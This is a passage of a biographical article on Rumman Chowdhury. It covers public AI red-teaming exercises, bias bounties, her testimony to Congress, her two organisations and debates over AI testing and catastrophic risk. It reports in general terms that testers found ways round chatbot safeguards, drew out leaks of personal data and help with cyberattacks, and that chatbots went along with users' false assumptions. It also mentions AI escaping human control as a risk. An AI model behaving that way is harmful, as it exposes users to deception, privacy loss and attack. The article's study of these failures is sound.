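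Researchers from Google and Cohere, two of the companies under test, helped write the report, and the organisers' partners saw it before publication. The authors said they had worked independently. They made the conversations available to researchers, who could check the analysis but not compare the companies.

### Bias in Asian languages

Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student who finished in the top ten at DEF CON, found that the models stated falsehoods as fact more often in German than in English. Humane Intelligence tested for such differences in a larger exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in November and December 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, the work crossed borders because no single organisation could test so many languages and cultures.

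More than 350 people from nine countries tested four large language models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (Singapore AISI, 2025). Part of the exercise took place in Singapore from November 3 to 5, and the rest took place online. Institutes in the region helped develop the method, and annotators assessed the answers for bias about culture, language, social class, gender, age and race.

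The models gave offensive or stereotyped answers in English and in eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay. IMDA published the results in February 2025 to show developers where their safeguards were weak. The exercise could show that such failures existed, but not how common they were in any one country, because the 350 participants averaged only about 40 for each of the nine countries and they too were looking for failures.

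Not all the participants were ordinary members of the public. The University of Tokyo (2024) reported that the six people from Japan at the Singapore event came from two universities, a national research institute, the country's AI safety institute and a deep learning association. Such a group knows the language and culture well but is unlikely to have encountered every kind of prejudice in Japan.

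The Singapore exercise went further than DEF CON in one respect, because a government agency had a use for the results. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data helped to build new tools such as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that developers can put to one model after another. Chowdhury and several other organisers co-wrote the paper. IMDA has since run a second challenge, in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested applications for leaks of private data instead of bias (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026).

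Chowdhury also worked with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, on violence against women and girls. In a 2023 UNESCO report, she and Dhanya Lakshmi examined how generative AI could make online harassment easier to produce and spread. UNESCO and Humane Intelligence followed the report in 2025 with a guide to red teaming for organisations without technical specialists.

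### The unpublished American report

Humane Intelligence ran two linked exercises with the US government in autumn 2024, and press reports have sometimes confused them. The first was an online contest within NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

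NIST published a report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe seven applications from five organisations, which NIST examined through tests of the model, red teaming and trials with users. The report combines expert judgements with the testers' own impressions. The trials with users partly address a common complaint about red teaming, because they can reveal problems that arise when nobody is trying to cause them. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this kind.

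The second exercise took place in person at CAMLIS in October 2024, and its report remains unpublished. The organisers drew the red team from the 30 highest scorers in the online contest. The testers attacked systems supplied by four companies or developers and judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for doing so. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports about 40 participants and lists the targets as Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatars and a security product from Robust Intelligence.

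The testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wired investigation. Some protections failed in languages other than English, and some systems disclosed personal data or helped with cyberattacks. The testers also found several of NIST's risk categories too vague to use, a finding that would have helped NIST as well as the companies.

A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report was never published. The reason is less certain. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, while a former NIST employee said that such studies had been very difficult to release under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The political explanation comes from unnamed sources, but it is plausible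 because the new administration later told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its risk framework. The administration's July 2025 AI plan also called for this kind of red teaming.

Kennedy and colleagues described the exercise in October 2025, but referred only to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner" and did not list the weaknesses. The Algorithmic Justice League had warned about this problem in its report on bounties. Smith (2022), in *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms*, summarises its recommendation that organisers guarantee some form of public disclosure. The company had controlled publication at Twitter, and having a public body as the partner at CAMLIS did not ensure publication either.

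### Criticism and the organisers' replies

Critics have asked whether people who volunteer to attack a chatbot can represent the public. DEF CON draws hackers, and even an open online contest attracts people with free time and an interest in AI. Kennedy and colleagues reply that red teams inside companies are often less diverse and tend to use the developer's definitions of harm. For their online contest, they invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers. Their defence is fair if the aim is to find more kinds of failure, but the success rates still aren't representative because they depend heavily on who is testing. At DEF CON, the judges accepted 58 of the 72 submissions from the top three contestants, or 81 percent, almost twice the overall rate.

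The results are also difficult to compare or repeat. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, Cohere's head of safety and a co-author of the DEF CON report, called red teaming of language models "super poorly defined". A model can answer the same question differently each time, and companies keep replacing their models. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, said that the organisers' agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like". CyberScoop expected those agreements to rule out any ranking of the models.

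The organisers argued that the DEF CON conversations could serve as a benchmark for later models. A developer could then repeat the questions, but could not reproduce how a determined person changes tactics after each answer. At a successor event at DEF CON in 2024, participants tested a single open model, OLMo, against the claims in its own documentation, and had to explain each failure in a written report. This design gave the judges a written standard and made it possible to name the model. *To Err is AI* (2024) counts 495 participants, 200 reports and $7,400 in rewards. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found the event more procedural than its predecessor, though judging a failure was still partly subjective.

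A broader criticism is that governments and companies claim too much for the method. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, examines how organisations differ in defining and carrying out red teaming. It accepts that red teaming can be useful, but argues that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a display of safety that protects nobody. The paper proposes a list of questions to guide each exercise.

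Humane Intelligence's researchers largely agreed. They told Iyengar that public red teaming was no substitute for other measures, and Kennedy and colleagues wrote that it was "not a silver bullet". They also cited Feffer and colleagues' paper. The two sides differ mainly over how much a public event adds. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see value in building public awareness of how these systems fail and in putting communities' concerns first. An event can do both even if its statistics are poor.

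But public awareness does not oblige a company to fix anything. The participating companies gained free testing and good publicity, and none of the organisers had the power to make them act on the results. Kennedy and colleagues answer that a government partner keeps the exercise closer to the public interest, and that small firms get tests they could not otherwise afford. Singapore supports their case better than the United States does, because IMDA published its findings and continued the work. However, IMDA too only asked developers to improve their models.

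### Later bounties and the move to Zindi

Humane Intelligence kept running bias bounties alongside these events. Humane Intelligence's *Programs and services* lists four sets of challenges in 2024 and 2025:

- From May to June 2024, contestants designed automated red teaming models to look for bias, factual errors and misdirection.
- From September to November 2024, they trained image-recognition models to detect disguised far-right propaganda in the Nordic region, with the company Revontulet.
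- From November 2024 to January 2025, they worked with the Indian Forest Service on fairer recommendations for where to plant trees.
- From October to November 2025, they studied how video-meeting software serves neurodivergent people, with Valence AI and CoNA Lab.

In 2021, Twitter had asked contestants for evidence of harm. Contestants in the later contests often had to build a remedy as well, which gave the partners something they could use. This was more demanding, even though most sets had easier and harder levels. The active community seems to have been fairly small, since one person won prizes in three of the four sets and several others won in two.

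The founders of Bias Buccaneers hoped that bias bounties would become as routine as bug bounties, but few organisations ran them. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a survey of programmes and research, found only five such programmes and recommended making them easier for organisations to adopt.

On December 2, 2025, several months after Chowdhury had stepped down as chief executive, Humane Intelligence announced that it would move its bounties to Zindi, a data science platform with users in more than 185 countries. It partnered with the nonprofit Radiant Earth, and the Heising-Simons Foundation provided the money. Humane Intelligence expected to lower its costs, reach people without advanced degrees and publish more results under open licences. Two bounties were in preparation, one on a farming chatbot and the knowledge of women farmers in Africa and India, and the other on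 moderating intimate images whose meaning depends on local culture.

Zindi would also standardise the scoring. Chowdhury's team at Twitter had read every entry by hand, which would be impractical for a permanent global programme. Standard scores make entries quicker to judge and easier to compare, but they suit some harms better than others. A program can count how often a model misclassifies a picture, while deciding whether an image is intimate in a particular culture still requires people who know that culture.

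## Public office, a new company and her views on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Public tests could expose faults in AI systems, but nobody had to fix them. From 2023, Chowdhury took that problem to legislators and governments.

### Harvard and Congress

After Twitter, Chowdhury became a Responsible AI fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. The center lists two public conversations she held in May 2023 on how outsiders could oversee generative AI, one with NIST researcher Reva Schwartz and the other with journalist Julia Angwin and data-sharing expert Brandon Silverman. The Daily Star's *Rumman Chowdhury* records her place on the TIME100 AI, Time magazine's list of influential people in AI, which first appeared in September 2023.

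Chowdhury testified to the House Science Committee on June 22, 2023. In her *Submitted Written Testimony* (Chowdhury, 2023), she asked Congress for access to AI models for independent researchers, money and legal protection for people who test those models, a federal office for responsible technology, and a global oversight body.

Her most specific argument was for legal protection. A company that commissions a red team gives the testers permission, but someone who finds a fault uninvited may face a lawsuit. The Justice Department had already narrowed its use of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But companies could still sue under the act, and the policy did not affect state laws, which are often vaguer. Chowdhury wanted Congress to close both gaps and extend the existing protections for security researchers to people who test AI.

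On access, she pointed to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which opens some platform data to researchers. She expected companies to object, citing privacy and trade secrets, and replied that new techniques let outsiders study sensitive data without exposing it. Her reply addresses privacy better than trade secrets, because an auditor's findings can themselves reveal how a product works.

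The federal office would lend staff to existing regulators and study how AI affects Americans. Chowdhury wanted the global body to deal only with problems too big for one country or company, and to have some enforcement power.

She returned to Congress on December 6, 2023, for a hearing on President Biden's executive order on AI. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, she asked for more money for NIST, where two former members of her Twitter team then worked. She also proposed a minimum standard for high-risk government uses of AI. An agency would have to show that spending money on an AI system works better than spending the same amount on improving what it already has. A benefits office, for example, would compare the software with hiring more caseworkers.

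Accenture's Fairness Tool did not assess whether a client should use a model at all, so this was a big change. Chowdhury cited as legal precedent *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against aptitude tests that shut out Black workers, even without intent to discriminate. She argued that government should also judge AI by its effects.

### Science Envoy and the Homeland Security board

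The State Department announced Chowdhury's selection as a US Science Envoy on March 13, 2024. She was the first envoy for AI and, the Dhaka Tribune reported, part of the programme's first all-female cohort. The programme began in 2010 and has had 30 envoys, according to Nextgov's *State selects 4 new Science Envoys* (2024). Envoys travel as private citizens, according to Esri, which employed another 2024 envoy. They meet officials and civil society groups abroad and advise the US government on where scientists could cooperate, but they do not make policy.

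There is little public record of what Chowdhury did in the post. Her Harvard biography mentions work on AI governance with a focus on emerging markets, and her writing from the period has the same emphasis. In Foreign Policy in September 2024, she argued that international talks on AI had not fully accounted for the needs of poorer countries. In February 2025, she warned in Compiler that "AI for Good" projects can test unproven technology on communities with few resources.

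Chowdhury stepped down as the Trump administration reorganised the office and revoked Biden-era safeguards, according to *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety* (Dasgupta, 2026), which gives no date. Her term may have been close to its end anyway, since an earlier group of envoys had one-year terms (Williams, *US State Department Names New Science Envoys*).

Chowdhury also sat on the Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. SecurityInfoWatch lists her among the board's 22 original members in April 2024, alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Delta Air Lines. The board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, pipelines and internet services. In November 2024, the department published a voluntary framework, written with the board's help, on who should do what to keep such systems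 safe.

The board, like META at Twitter, ended after new leaders took over. According to a letter from the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025), the acting secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board itself, effective March 7.

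### Two organisations called Humane Intelligence

A few months later, Chowdhury stepped down as chief executive of her nonprofit, Humane Intelligence. She probably did so between April 26, 2025, when SCAI's *Rumman Chowdhury* (2025) still gave her that title, and June 11, by which time the nonprofit was calling her its co-founder and "Distinguished Advisor". She founded a company, also called Humane Intelligence, as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose.

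Mala Kumar took over the nonprofit as interim executive director, and Aspen Digital's *Mala Kumar* now lists her as executive director. She had managed the team behind the first AI safety benchmark of MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, and run GitHub's programme on technology for social good.

The nonprofit kept the bias bounties, the public red teaming events and the red teaming web application it launched in 2025. It has also taken on new subjects. In November 2025, Humane Intelligence (2025) announced a working group on AI in public health with Rumi Chunara of New York University.

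Tech Policy Press describes Chowdhury's company as making "inclusive infrastructure for Generative AI evaluation". In 2026, the podcast Future Around & Find Out described the company's purpose as making generative AI "safe, trustworthy, and compliant". Neither description names a product or customer, though "compliant" suggests that the company sells to organisations that must follow rules.

The nonprofit can accept charitable donations but cannot distribute profits to owners, while the company can raise money from investors and pay them a return. The company's charter obliges its directors to consider the public purpose as well as investors' returns, but outsiders generally cannot sue the directors for neglecting that purpose.

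In December 2023, after OpenAI fired and rehired its chief executive, Chowdhury wrote in The Information that "companies will serve the public good when it aligns with profit". This applies to her own company too, because an evaluator that depends on its clients' fees has a reason not to upset them. Parity had the same reason when it sold audits.

The shared name has caused lasting confusion. In February 2026 Dasgupta still called Chowdhury chief executive of the nonprofit, as does Chowdhury's website. Dasgupta also wrote that Chowdhury had led responsible AI at the US Department of Defense. This is probably a mistake, since no such job appears in the other accounts of her career.

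### Moral outsourcing and the right to repair

Chowdhury coined "moral outsourcing" in about 2018 and was still making the argument in 2026. "AI isn't doing anything," she told Future Around & Find Out. People decide to lay off workers or refuse to pay for medical treatment, even if they use software to do it. When a company says AI eliminated a job, the technology seems unstoppable and the worker has nobody to argue with. The manager who chose the system has to defend that choice if the worker can name them. She also complained that AI companies were rewriting their terms of service to avoid liability.

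The argument is convincing when somebody approved the decision, but it is harder to apply to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent may do something that its developer, the business that bought it and the employee who started it all failed to foresee. People are still responsible, but that does not settle which of them should pay. One solution is product liability law, which can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defect without proof of carelessness. Chowdhury herself said she was more excited about agents than about any earlier form of AI.

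In a 2024 TED talk, she argued that people should have a "right to repair" AI systems. The phrase comes from a campaign by farmers and other owners to fix their own machines, including tractors whose manufacturers restrict access to the software. The access and legal protection she had requested from Congress would let people look for faults, and a right to repair would also let them act on what they find.

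The comparison with tractors has limits. A farmer who replaces a part changes one machine, but millions of people may use the same chatbot on a company's servers, so a correction for one user can change the answers everyone else gets. Someone who can remove a bad safeguard can also remove a good one. People can already modify models that they download and run themselves. For models that run on a company's servers, it would be more practical to require the company to fix faults that outsiders have documented.

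### What testing can prove

Chowdhury called most AI benchmarks "basically spelling tests" in the same 2026 interview. A model can answer a fixed set of legal questions correctly but still mislead a tenant who describes a problem badly or has misunderstood the law. At her DEF CON contest, chatbots had often gone along with users' false assumptions.

In an undated interview after founding the company, she told TechSurge that evaluation was the most neglected part of AI development. Developers need to decide what "good" means for a particular group of users, and she objected that AI companies often decide this alone. Finance, aviation and healthcare have independent inspectors, but AI has no comparable profession.

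Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, makes a similar argument by comparing AI testing to drug approval. Regulators approve a drug for a certain illness, dose and type of patient, not as safe in general, and she wants AI tests to be as specific.

Tests of real use are slow and expensive, and a company may replace the model before the results are ready. Developers can run a benchmark on every new version and compare the scores. They need both kinds of test, but a high benchmark score is poor evidence that a product is safe for its users.

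At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Chowdhury went further and told Dasgupta that the world lacks rigorous scientific methods for testing AI safety. A simple calculation shows part of the difficulty. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a share p of conversations, and testers try n independent conversations typical of real use. The chance that they see no failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

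If one in 10,000 conversations produces a failure, testers need about 30,000 conversations to reduce the chance of seeing none to 5 percent. At the same rate, a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 failures daily. The estimate of 30,000 assumes that testers recognise every failure and know what typical use looks like, and that the model behaves the same way under test as in normal use.

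Her criticism also applies to her own public exercises. They found weaknesses, but finding a fault takes much less evidence than proving that a system is safe.

Chowdhury was equally critical of the voluntary pledges companies make at AI summits. "It's lovely PR and great optics," she said, but safety work needs a legal basis to survive changes of owner or government. Her experience at Twitter and in Washington supports this, although legislators can also repeal laws.

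### General intelligence and extinction

Chowdhury thinks future dangers get too much attention compared with present harms, though she does not dismiss them. In her June 2023 testimony, she wrote that "reality is not a movie" and recalled that when she started at Accenture, people were already asking whether AI would end humanity.

At the December hearing, a congressman asked the witnesses what kept them awake at night. Chowdhury named bias in systems already in use. Another witness, Samuel Hammond, named artificial general intelligence, which could in principle do anything a human can, and cited forecasts that it could arrive as soon as 2026. Chowdhury still wanted the planned US AI Safety Institute to study future risks as well as discrimination. She told TechSurge that people should not focus solely on speculative existential threats when misinformation and damage to mental health were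 already visible.

One version of her argument is that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms happening now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not show whether the two concerns compete for government and foundation money or for legislators' time, and they may.

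Researchers who take catastrophic risk seriously have a stronger reply. Society can usually correct a biased lending model after people discover the harm, but it might not be able to recover if an AI system escapes human control. If effective safeguards take years to develop, work on them has to begin before the danger is visible. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made this case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), and counted social injustice among the harms that AI could make worse. A modest probability of catastrophe is enough for their argument if the loss would be permanent.

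Recent progress has strengthened the case for starting early. Chowdhury discussed general intelligence on the American radio programme Science Friday in April 2025. A month earlier, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. That task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On November 20, 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the doubling time was now about 3.6 months, and that public models reached task lengths of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

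Those results make it hard to treat highly capable AI as a remote prospect, but they do not establish that a catastrophe is likely. METR measured the 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, the kind of test that Chowdhury considers too narrow, but it also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score. A model can finish a day's programming and still give a tenant bad legal advice, and both the ability and the failure matter.

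The two sides agree on much of what should be done. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to require AI developers to give outside auditors extensive access to their models. Chowdhury had asked Congress for something similar a year earlier. In California, an expert panel recommended independent evaluation of advanced models and possible protection for whistleblowers. LAist reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind a vetoed bill on catastrophic AI risks, praised the panel's report. By October 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

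Politicians can also use the distraction argument against regulation of any kind. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism, a movement whose members have long warned of AI catastrophe, for promoting "doom". Critics called the attacks a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. Chowdhury, by contrast, wants binding rules for the harms she puts first.

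The main practical disagreement is over what auditors should examine first. Chowdhury told Congress in 2023 that there were too few trained independent auditors and that technology companies often hired the best of them. As long as auditors are scarce, checking whether a model could help build a weapon leaves them less time to check how it treats people who apply for benefits.
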